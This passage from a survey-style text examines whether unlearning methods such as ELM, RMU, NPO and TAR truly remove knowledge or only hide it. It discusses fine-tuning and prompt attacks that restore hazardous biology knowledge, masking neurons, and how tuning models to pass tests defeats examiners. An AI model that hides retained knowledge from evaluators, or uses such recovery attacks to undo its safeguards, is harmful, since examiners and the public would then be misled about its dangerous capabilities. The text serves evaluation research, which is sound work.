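Lee and colleagues could tell that their matched model still had a head start on Korean because they had also trained a model that never learned it. An examiner of a real model rarely has such a model for comparison. With access to the weights, the examiner can record the model's internal activity, or train it further and see what knowledge returns. With only the answers, the examiner can look for small oddities that unlearning leaves in the text. ELM is a natural method to examine because its developers tuned it to produce fluent, ignorant answers.

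### Reading answers from internal activity

A model might work out the right answer and then fail to give it. To check for this, researchers record the activations at one layer while the model reads a question, and train a *linear probe* to pick the right option from them. For each option j, the probe has a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and a number $b_j$, and it chooses

$$\hat{\jmath}=\arg\max_j\left(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{a}+b_j\right)$$

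where **a** is the list of activations. Training adjusts only the probe, on questions whose answers the examiner knows, and leaves the model alone. If the probe then does well on new questions, the activations at that layer contain information about the right answer, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. The examiner needs the weights for this, since a chat service shows its users only text.

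Gandikota and colleagues probed every layer of Zephyr-7B after ELM, using the same setup that Li and colleagues used for RMU. The probes' accuracy was close to chance at every layer for both biology and cybersecurity. After representation noising, a third method that pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise, probes could still recover some of the cybersecurity answers.

This result rules out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the answer as before and the last few layers suppress it, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. RMU passes the same test, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it had seemed to remove. A probe reads only what the model computes for a particular prompt. If a change in the early layers stops the model from looking up a fact, the fact never reaches the later layers, and a probe there won't find it even if it is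 still in the weights. ELM's adapters are in layers 4 to 7, early enough to work this way.

Gandikota and colleagues also measured the norm, or overall size, of the activations at each layer. On forget-set text, both ELM and RMU produced unusual activations in the early layers. After RMU the norms stayed abnormal throughout the model, while after ELM they returned to their usual size in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that ELM changes how the model first processes the concept but leaves the later work of predicting text intact, which would explain why its prose is better. That is plausible, but a norm reduces thousands of numbers to one, so two sets of activations can have the same norm and still represent completely different things.

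The team's third piece of evidence comes from an automated attack that searches for a string of 20 tokens that, when added to a question, makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase. The search uses gradients, so it also requires the weights, although the result is an ordinary prompt. The attack succeeded on the original models within 200 steps. ELM resisted it for more than 5,000, and a faster attack on a cybersecurity question also failed.

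In the example that Gandikota and colleagues print, the attack's set phrase only restates the question, so writing it requires no knowledge of biology. A model that had never studied the subject would presumably give in to the attack about as easily as the original, then continue with something wrong. The ELM model wrote about a Japanese band in one case and advertised an essay-writing service in another. Its resistance may therefore come from training that steers it away from the topic, which is a useful safeguard but weak evidence of ignorance.

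### Probes need a never-learned model too

Gandikota and colleagues compared their probes' accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing, but a never-learned model might well score higher than that. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered about 40% of the biology questions correctly, partly by using clues in the options. A probe could learn to use such clues too.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline for image classifiers in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They made classifiers forget classes of pictures, such as airplanes, until the models rarely or never gave the forgotten label. They then replaced the last layer with a new one, called a probe, and trained only that layer on pictures from all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The table shows how often the probe recognized pictures from a single forgotten class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections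 with 10 and 100 classes.

| Probe accuracy on the forgotten class (percent) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Never-learned model | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Training on random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 67.1 | 67.2 |

The never-learned model had seen no labeled airplanes, yet a probe could pick out airplanes from its features 77% of the time, because features learned from other objects carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-100 the never-learned model even scored higher than the original. An examiner who expected a probe to score at chance would wrongly conclude that the never-learned model had been trained on the data in question.

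With the right baseline, a model that never learned the class, the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on random labels is 15 points above the baseline, so it probably kept much of what it had learned about airplanes. SCRUB and gradient ascent are below the baseline on CIFAR-10, and all three methods are below it on CIFAR-100.

Gao and colleagues found a more direct sign of hiding in the last layer. An image classifier compares a picture's features with a list of weights for each class and chooses the best match. After unlearning, the list for the forgotten class no longer lined up with that class's features, while the lists for the other classes still did. They then repeated the unlearning but trained only the last layer. Training on random labels again reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept accuracy on the others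 at 93.4%. The features in that model were identical to the original's, so a model can score zero on a class even when the rest of the network hasn't changed.

A language model has no single list of weights for "biology", so unlearning can't hide a whole subject in quite this way. The main lesson that carries over from these experiments is the need for a baseline. Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties the last layer to the average features of each class, so that unlearning has to change the features. With one method, it lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%. They count this as an improvement on the never-learned model's 77%, but it would be too low if the goal were to imitate that model.

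### Distance from models that never learned

An examiner can compare the model's activations directly with those of several never-learned models instead of using a probe. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without one of its classes and used the variation among them as the standard for comparison.

They compared models with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

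$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\;\|YY^{\top}\|}$$

X and Y contain the two models' activations for the same pictures, one row per picture, with the average subtracted. Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar the first model's activations are for two of the pictures. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of pictures have similar activations in both models, even if the models encode them in different neurons, and it reaches 1 when the patterns of similarity match completely.

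On pictures from the forgotten class, the CKA between pairs of never-learned models was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. Another never-learned model, held back as a check, was within this range at 0.80. The models produced by all seven unlearning methods were outside it. Several of these methods had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero while keeping it above 97% on the rest, which would usually count as success.

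Yong and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by retraining the models on five pictures from the forgotten class. They counted how many passes through these pictures each model needed to recognize 90% of new pictures from that class.

| Model | CKA, forgotten class | Runs that recovered | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-learned | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 |
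| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than the never-learned models and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, so they probably stored something about the missing class. SCRUB's quick recovery is weaker evidence, because by then the model got every picture from the other classes wrong, and a model can score well on the missing class just by giving every picture that label.

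Amnesiac had by far the least natural activations, and it never recovered in the time allowed. Activations far from those of a never-learned model can therefore mean either that knowledge remains or that the method has damaged the model. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as a sign of inconsistency with retraining, but they don't take a result inside it as proof of forgetting.

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found a similar split between outputs and activations in models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, made them unlearn some of the questions, and compared them with reference models fine-tuned only on the retained questions. Six unlearning methods at three strengths produced 234 unlearned models. In 170 of them, accuracy on the retained questions stayed at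 70% or more.

Each of these 170 models has two accuracies, one on the forgotten questions and one on the retained questions. In 132 models, unlearning brought this pair of scores closer to that of the never-learned reference model. In 159 models, it moved the activations farther from the reference model's. At least 121 models (132 + 159 − 170) must therefore show both changes.

The distance may have increased partly because the original and the reference model start from the same weights and share most of their training data, so their activations are probably close to begin with. Almost any further training will then move the original away from the reference, whether or not it removes any knowledge. The finding undermines the idea that similar scores indicate a similar model, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge is left.

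A simpler test from the same study says more about leftover knowledge. Khan and colleagues trained a further set of models with the answer options in shuffled order, and then asked the forgotten questions with the options rearranged. On ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% correctly and the reference model 6%. This test needs only the answers, plus a reference model for comparison. Without the reference, 25% would look like guessing. (The 6% is oddly low for multiple choice, so the forgotten questions may have been unusually hard ones.)

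The team also checked whether the usual experiments are sound. MMBench, a popular test for these models, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. Because questions repeat, a random split also puts about half of the questions to be forgotten into the retain set, so the model is trained to retain some of what it should forget.

### Bringing the knowledge back

Training the model further is a more direct test of stored knowledge than any comparison of activations. It requires access to the weights, or a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models. Gandikota and colleagues tested their own method, ELM, by training the ELM version of Zephyr-7B on the original forget set. The biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering about 36% of the lost accuracy, and the cybersecurity score rose from 27.2% to 29.4%, recovering about 13%. They concluded that retraining can bring erased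 knowledge back, but that ELM makes this harder.

A larger comparison came out much worse for ELM. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each during training. With one published model added, they had 65 unlearned models. They tried 11 attacks on every one. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations or weights. (ELM's first author, Rohit Gandikota, was one of the researchers.)

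To choose the best version for each method, they used a score that rewards forgetting and penalizes damage:

$$S=\frac{(W_{\text{orig}}-W_{\text{unl}})-(U_{\text{orig}}-U_{\text{unl}})}{W_{\text{orig}}-0.25}$$

W is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and U is an average over three tests of general ability. Both are measured on the original model and the unlearned one. A perfect method scores 1. Before any attack, ELM lowered W from 0.70 to 0.24 and U only from about 0.65 to 0.62. Its score of 0.95 was the second highest in the study, after circuit breaking at 0.96.

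The table shows the biology scores of some of these models before and after the most successful attack of each kind. The last column rates each model's long written answers out of 10.

| Method | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
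| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

After the most effective tampering attack, the ELM model scored as high as the original model, and none of the eight methods scored higher. Tampering recovered less knowledge from the RMU model, whose prose ELM was meant to improve on.

The recovery also took very little training. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and each method that had kept the model useful regained more than 30 points under fine-tuning. A single step raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

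Che and colleagues had no never-learned Llama to put through the same attacks, so in principle some of the gain could be new learning. But most of it must have been in the weights already, because the attacks used so little text. If each of the 128 examples was 512 tokens long, the limit for the texts used in unlearning, a model was trained on about 65,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology, more than 4,000 times as many, and those models still lagged behind the unfiltered one. Llama-3 is a stronger model and may learn faster, but hardly 4,000 times faster.

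The prompt attacks are harder to interpret. ELM's score rose by 14 points to 38%, the largest gain of any method, although the earlier attack by Gandikota and colleagues had failed completely. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models got about the same score on these questions without having learned the subject. The prompt may have revived little more than the model's ability to use clues in the options. The same reasoning applies to TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, which stayed at 36% after the best attack. TAR's result is also less remarkable because the model can no longer write properly.

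ELM may have held up so much better in its developers' own test because the two experiments used different models and different versions of ELM. The attacks differed too, since Gandikota and colleagues report only one fine-tuning attack, whereas Che and colleagues tried many and report the best. An attacker needs only one that works, so Che and colleagues' approach is the better guide to risk. It also gives better evidence of what the weights contain, because a weak attack can fail even when the knowledge is still there.

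Tampering can also be informative about models whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute used prompt attacks it had kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning still matched or beat them on 60 models. A developer can use fine-tuning to roughly estimate how much a clever prompt might someday extract. All of these results come from variants of one 8-billion-parameter model, so other models may behave differently.

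#### Neurons that mask knowledge

Fast recovery suggests that unlearning adds something to a model that further training can easily undo. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for that addition in two language models with 3 billion parameters. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer:

$$A=h\times\frac{\partial P(y\,|\,x)}{\partial h}$$

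Here h is the neuron's activation and P(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x. The neuron's activity makes the right answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

Suppose two neurons each contribute +2 to the score of a fact. Unlearning could reduce both contributions to zero, which would erase the fact. It could also leave them unchanged and give a third neuron a contribution of −4. The total is zero either way, and the model's answers would look the same. But in the second case, anything that disturbs the third neuron brings the fact back.

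Yang and colleagues compared the contributions before and after unlearning for several common methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. In most cases, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. The new masking neurons were mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier tokens a model uses, so they seem to work by cutting the link between a question and the stored fact.

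The formula only estimates the effect of a tiny change in a neuron, which may differ from the effect of removing the neuron. The researchers therefore tested the idea by training models using gradient ascent with a retain term and an added penalty on any growth in negative contributions. If masking is what makes knowledge easy to recover, less of it should be recoverable from models trained with this penalty.

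Researchers unlearned facts about celebrities, retrained each model on a tenth of them, and tested it on the rest. Llama-3.2 got 48.1% of the remaining questions right without the penalty and 14.8% with it. The score was 52.6% with RMU and 68.4% with plain gradient ascent. Even harmless training on 1,000 general instructions brought back 33.3% without the penalty and 13.3% with it.

The comparison supports the masking explanation, but the low scores don't show that the knowledge was removed. The questions had three options, so guessing would give 33%. The team kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so a model that repeats its old answers will score near zero whatever it has stored. The test was also probably small, because several of the percentages are exact multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests about 20 questions.

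In the same experiments, one method went too far. When Yang and colleagues read intermediate layers for a preference between the right answer and one wrong one, the model unlearned without the penalty chose correctly only about 20% of the time in some layers. A never-learned model should be near 50%. Reversing every choice would give the right answer about 80% of the time, so those layers still contained the answer.

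They did not test ELM, but its design makes masking likely. Each of its rank-4 adapters responds to only four of the thousands of directions in a matrix's input, and the matrix processes the rest of the input exactly as before. The layers after the adapters keep all their original weights. A change this small can stop a model from retrieving its knowledge of biology, but it is very unlikely to have overwritten all of it. This fits the complete recovery that Che and colleagues observed.

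### Traces in ordinary answers

An examiner without access to the weights can still look for signs that somebody has altered the model. Chen and colleagues call these signs *unlearning traces* and trained classifiers to find them. They collected answers from four models and from versions of those models unlearned with RMU or NPO. Half the answers were to WMDP questions and half were to unrelated questions from MMLU. A small network then learned to tell whether a single answer came from the original or the unlearned version, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

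| Accuracy from text alone (percent) | WMDP questions | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 91 | 54 |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 79 |
| RMU, Qwen2.5-14B | 95 | 77 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 94 | 96 |
| NPO, Zephyr-7B | 99–100 | 99–100 |

RMU can be detected from a model's answers to WMDP questions, which are often gibberish. On unrelated questions, its traces are almost undetectable in Zephyr-7B but clearer in the larger models. NPO changes a model's writing on every subject, so it can be detected from answers to any question. Detection also depends on the classifier's training data, since classifiers trained only on answers to WMDP questions did little better than chance on most unrelated questions.

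These figures are for single answers, so they understate what an examiner could learn by asking many questions. If a classifier is right 79% of the time, as it is for Llama-3.1-8B, and its mistakes are independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 21 answers will be right more than 99% of the time.

Someone with the model's weights can usually detect unlearning from one answer. Chen and colleagues trained another classifier on the activations just before the model computes its next-token scores. On a mix of WMDP and MMLU questions, it recognized RMU in about 98 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In Zephyr-7B, the clearest simple shift on unrelated questions was in the seventh layer. By the final layer, the shift was no longer visible along the main direction of variation, but a network could still learn to detect it.

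Training these classifiers requires answers or activations from both the original model and the unlearned one, and an outside examiner may not have the original. A classifier trained on a different model sometimes works. One trained on Zephyr's activations recognized RMU in Yi-34B with 99% accuracy and in Llama-3.1-8B with 75%. But one trained on Llama scored only 49 to 58% on the other three models.

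Chen and colleagues then tried to identify the forgotten subject from several features of the next-token probabilities, including entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all the probability on one token. They could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a question belonged to that subject. NPO was the easiest to detect because its models' predictions had unusually low entropy. A model that was never trained on a subject should, if anything, have higher entropy on it.

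The experiments concentrate on RMU and NPO, and neither method trains a model to write fluently about the subject it has lost. The text classifier's 91% on WMDP questions may depend heavily on broken prose, so we can't assume it holds for ELM. But ELM models call harmless questions dangerous and ask for a more cheerful topic, which a classifier could easily learn to detect. An examiner with the weights could start by looking for the unusual early-layer activations that Gandikota and colleagues measured.

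The classifiers also learned to separate an unlearned model from the original, which still answers the questions correctly. A never-learned model would also differ from the original, because it gives wrong answers on the missing subject and because separately trained models differ in style. In another test, Chen and colleagues showed that classifiers can distinguish different models and their unlearned versions. High accuracy against the original may therefore mean that the classifier has detected unlearning, or only ignorance.

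To separate the two, the classifier would have to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' models would suit this well. A researcher could apply ELM to the unfiltered model and collect the resulting model's answers along with those of several filtered models. Some filtered models should be left out of the classifier's training, so that it can't succeed just by memorizing each one's style. If it still picked out the ELM model, the difference would be a sign of unlearning rather than missing knowledge.

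## Why a test weakens when models are trained to pass it

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to distinguish ELM models from models that never learned the subject. ELM's developers could add the classifier's output to their loss and train until it no longer separated the two. The classifier would then be nearly useless on the new model, though it would still work on the older ones. The same can happen to any *ignorance signature*, a feature of a model's answers that examiners expect of a never-learned model and treat as evidence that the knowledge is absent. Examples are fluent wrong answers and a normal level of confidence.

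### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government may notice that prices rise when more money is in circulation. If it then sets a target for the money supply, banks and their customers may change their habits, and prices and the money supply may stop moving together. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

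*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In unlearning, the goal G is how much of the knowledge is gone, and the measure M is the score on some test.

In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise ε. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, then

$$M=G+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[G\,|\,M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,m$$

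where the σ² terms are their variances. If the variances are equal, a model that scores two points above average has, on average, only one point more of what the developer wanted. A developer who unlearns a model with 30 different settings and keeps the best scorer has therefore selected partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an examiner who knows the variances can discount the score.

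The *extremal* variant occurs when optimization pushes the measure into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, a lower score on a biology quiz means less knowledge of biology. But a model that never learned the material still gets some questions right from clues in the options. Once an unlearned model scores below that level, a further drop is more likely to reflect damage or avoidance of the right answer than more forgetting.

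*Causal* Goodhart effects come from intervening on the system. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else as it was, like a teacher who changes the grades. Training a model to write fluently about a subject it is supposed to have unlearned is close to metric manipulation, the variant that matters most here.

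The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. It would apply if a regulator required models to pass a test before release and developers looked for the easiest way to pass.

### What a pass is worth

A signature is evidence of ignorance because models with suppressed knowledge rarely show it. But a developer can train a model to show the signature, and if changing the model's answers is easier than removing its knowledge, the training will mostly change the answers. The signature then becomes common among models with suppressed knowledge, so finding it is only weak evidence that a model is ignorant.

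Bayes' rule shows how much is lost. The odds that a model never learned the subject, after it has shown the signature, are

$$\frac{P(\text{never-learned}\,|\,\text{pass})}{P(\text{suppressed}\,|\,\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\,|\,\text{never-learned})}{P(\text{pass}\,|\,\text{suppressed})}\times\frac{P(\text{never-learned})}{P(\text{suppressed})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the signature appears in 90% of never-learned models and 5% of suppressed ones, and that the examiner considers the two equally likely before the test. A pass multiplies the odds that the model never learned the subject by 90/5 = 18, which gives a probability of 95%. If developers then tune the suppressed models for the signature and 80% of them show it, a pass multiplies the odds by only 90/80 = 1.125, and the probability is 53%.

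The test has become less reliable, even though the tuned models may know no more than the old ones did. An examiner who still treats a pass as 95% reliable will be wrong about nearly half of the models that pass.

Not every developer will tune for the signature, and the loss depends on how many do:

| Share of suppressed models tuned for the signature | Suppressed models that pass | Probability that a passing model never learned the subject |
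|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| One in ten | 12.5% | 88% |
| Half | 42.5% | 68% |
| All | 80% | 53% |

An examiner who knows how a model was made can use the row that applies to it. If the developers didn't know about the test, a pass is as informative as it ever was.

More tests would help only if they were independent, which is unlikely because a single round of training can improve many features of a model's answers at once. Even if they were independent, at a factor of 1.125 each, it would take 25 passes to match one pass from before the tuning.

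### Whether suppressed models rarely pass

The argument assumes that the signature was good evidence before anyone trained for it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) checked this for 12 common measures in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small models on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, presented in various ways, and 30 more on similar text without those facts. They calculated how often each measure would correctly rank a random pair with one model from each group. The truth ratio was right in 95% of cases and ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, in 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

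But the 30 models with the knowledge had not undergone unlearning. The 95% shows that the truth ratio separates models that know the facts from models that don't when nobody has tried to hide anything. For suppressed models, Dorna and colleagues used a different check. They took unlearned models that a measure had classified as successes, trained them briefly on the forgotten facts, and compared the change in the measure with the change in a never-learned model given the same training:

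$$R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{never-learned}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\;1\right)$$

R is 1 if the unlearned model relearns no faster than the never-learned one. For the truth ratio, R was 0.43, so models that had passed typically relearned the facts more than twice as fast as never-learned models. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, but it was among the easier measures for a suppressed model to pass. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of audit to models that also process images, and likewise warns that measures can miss knowledge a model still encodes.

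For some signatures the assumption fails from the start. Many unlearned models score about 25% on WMDP, which is chance, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored well above that on the biology questions. If that is typical, chance scores are more common among suppressed models than among never-learned ones, and such a score should lower the examiner's confidence that the model never learned the material.

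### How benchmarks reward the signature

Choosing among finished models by their test scores has a similar effect to putting a measure into the loss, as ELM's developers did with fluency. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight unlearning methods 27 trials with different settings, then picked the best trial by how much the model had forgotten and how useful it remained. They didn't consider privacy in this choice because the privacy measures need a never-learned model. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) included a privacy measure in the choice.

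| Method | Privacy score, chosen without it | Privacy score, chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on plausible false answers (Mekala and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The two studies tried different settings and may have combined the privacy tests differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But both used the same methods, and much of the gain probably came from choosing the settings based on the score.

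Yoon and colleagues argue that benchmarks apply this pressure to the whole field. Most count a model as successful if it fails to produce the reference answer. Methods designed to block answers are therefore "structurally advantaged", since they optimize exactly what the benchmark counts. Researchers then build on the winners, and "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression. The benchmarks differ in how far they guard against this:

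| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a never-learned model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fictitious authors | Yes, though several later papers leave it out |
| MUSE | News articles and books | For privacy leaks only; for text and facts, less overlap always counts as better |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge about famous subjects | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous technical knowledge | No |

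This argument is about scoring rules. Yoon and colleagues don't measure how much the rules have influenced which methods researchers develop, but the results of Dorna and colleagues show that the incentive exists. They included the never-learned model in their ranking, where it scored 0.31 for forgetting. Six of the eight unlearning methods scored higher, with gradient ascent at 0.97, so a perfect imitation of the never-learned model would have ranked seventh out of nine on that score alone.

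Combining several scores reduces the problem without solving it. The overall ranking used the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, which is low if any one of them is low. The never-learned model came first with 0.58, ahead of the best unlearning method at 0.53. But a method that scored 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00 on the three parts would get

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.60}+\frac{1}{0.80}+\frac{1}{1.00}}\approx0.77$$

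and so beat the model it is supposed to imitate, by forgetting more than there was to forget.

Three of TOFU's designers also worked on *OpenUnlearning*, which appeared before the criticism by Yoon and colleagues and partly anticipates it. Its researchers treat the measures themselves as something to test, and they released more than 450 models so that others can test them too. They warn that as the measures improve, researchers will need new adversarial models to challenge them. They agree with the critics about forgetting too much, and say that a developer should detect when a model's behavior has returned to its "default" state and stop unlearning there.

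A defender of WMDP could reply that it is enough for a model to fail to answer, since the danger comes from what users can extract. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. They object to calling the result unlearning, and to relying on it when someone may fine-tune the model or when the data's influence must be removed.

#### Good scores with the content intact

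*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of misleading scores on TOFU. The paper reports the probability of the true answer, ROUGE, and a version of the truth ratio, all defined so that lower values suggest better forgetting.

In one example, gradient ascent was supposed to make a model forget the professions of an author's parents. The model answered by repeating the word "always", and all three scores were 0.00. In the other, the question was which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. Before unlearning, the model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

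A model that had never heard of her might also guess English, so this example proves little on its own. In a broader and more convincing comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues had another language model rate how similar answers were in meaning to the original ones. The NPO model's answers were considerably more similar than a retrained model's. Yet in their main results, where NPO also had a retain term, its combined forgetting score was 0.58, the same as the retrained model's. A developer who compared only the scores would have concluded that the match was perfect.

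### Why changing the answers is cheaper

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the surviving content to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, others rise, and most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely. Many of these are paraphrases of the answer the model was supposed to forget.

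Suppose a model gives probability 0.60 to the exact sentence in the forget set, 0.30 to paraphrases of it and 0.10 to everything else. Training lowers the exact sentence to 0.01 and raises the other two proportionally, which brings the paraphrases to 0.74. A test that measures only the exact sentence shows a sixtyfold drop, but the probability that the model reveals the fact has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.75.

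Their remedy is to penalize the paraphrases too. One version unlearns the model's most likely next tokens along with the true token, and another samples whole answers and adds them to the forget set. Both versions made both the true answer and its close alternatives less likely, and a language model judged the results more natural and less like the original answers.

One objection to the whole argument is that, if a model can easily be trained to show one signature, a developer could train for many, such as making the expected error on every paraphrase and being able to use a passage that contains the answer. Each requirement rules out some ways of hiding the knowledge, and with enough requirements, removing the knowledge might be the easiest way to meet them all.

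For signatures in the outputs, the evidence is against this. The matching experiment with Korean text was close to the limiting case, since its target was a never-learned model's entire distribution over next tokens, and the matched model still relearned much faster. (Distillation into fresh weights largely avoids the problem.)

#### Signatures inside the model

A developer could instead add a requirement on what happens inside the model. Lee, Kim and Jo propose the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses *activation patching*. They run the original model on a question and its answer, replace the activations at one layer with those of another model, and see how much the log-probability of the answer falls. If it falls a lot, the inserted activations lacked the fact. Let $\Delta_l$ be the drop at layer l with a never-learned model's activations and $\Delta'_l$ the drop with the unlearned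 model's. The score for one question is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l\cdot\text{clip}\left(\Delta'_l/\Delta_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l\Delta_l}$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1, and the sums include only layers where $\Delta_l$ is above 0.05. A score of 0 means that the original model can still read the fact from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means that it can read no more than from a never-learned model's. As a check, models trained on half of the forget set scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

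In one example, a model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13 (counting from 0), the never-learned model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, so that layer counted as 23% erased. Across all layers, the erasure score was 0.21. A simpler method, which converts each layer's activations directly into predictions, had given 0.80 and would have missed most of the knowledge that remained.

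Simply training a model to answer "I don't know" had an even shallower effect. One such model averaged 0.08 over 361 questions, but it scored 0.62 on the yes-or-no questions, perhaps because "I don't know" contradicts a plain "yes" more directly than it contradicts a name or a book title. The model gives that answer just as clearly on the other questions, even though almost nothing has changed inside it.

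Training on plausible false answers, the method of Mekala and colleagues, is an exception to this pattern. It scored 0.82, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. Although it was designed to produce a natural-looking signature, it changed the model's internals more than NPO, which scored 0.62, or RMU, which scored 0.67. So even if changing outputs is easy, a method aimed at outputs can also change the inside of the model.

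There are two reasons for caution. The model had 1 billion parameters and learned the facts through fine-tuning, and facts learned this way are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. The score also shares a weakness of probes, which miss a stored fact if unlearning blocks its retrieval in an early layer. Lee, Kim and Jo partly address this second concern with evidence from brief retraining, which should quickly restore a blocked fact. In models whose scores indicated erasure, retraining changed the score about as much as it did in a never-learned model.

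They also propose including UDS in the score developers use to choose a model, which would make UDS a target too. They validated it on models that nobody had trained to pass it. A developer who used it as a loss could change the form of the activations until the original model could no longer decode them. Choosing among a few dozen finished models puts much less pressure on the score than training against it, so UDS may remain useful for selection long after it has become useless as a training loss.

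### Training for resistance to relearning

The loss could also include resistance to relearning, the property that separates suppression from removal. During unlearning, the developer simulates attackers who train the model further, and rewards weights from which these attackers recover little. In a simple form, this adds a term to the usual objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[\ell_{\text{know}}(A(\theta))\right]$$

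A(θ) is the model's weights after attack A, $\ell_{\text{know}}$ is its error on the forgotten subject, λ is a coefficient, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the developer simulates. A model whose knowledge is hidden but easily recovered would do badly on the new term.

The term covers only the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$, and these have to be short. If a simulated attack takes 50 steps, each step of unlearning requires at least 50 extra training steps, so nobody can routinely simulate an attacker who trains for 10,000 steps. A real attacker can also choose a different learning rate or dataset. There is therefore reason to expect that the resistance will fade against attacks not used in training, but testing this fairly would mean leaving some kinds of attack out of training and checking whether the model also withstands them.

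Resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to another, as earlier unlearned models show. RMU and ELM both withstood automated jailbreak searches in their developers' tests, but tampering restored much of the unlearned knowledge. Neither method trains against simulated relearning, so these cases only suggest what might happen to a method that does.

TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up best in the comparison by Che and colleagues, but the model trained with it could no longer write properly. That model may have resisted training on biology because TAR had removed its knowledge of the subject, or because the model had become hard to train on anything.

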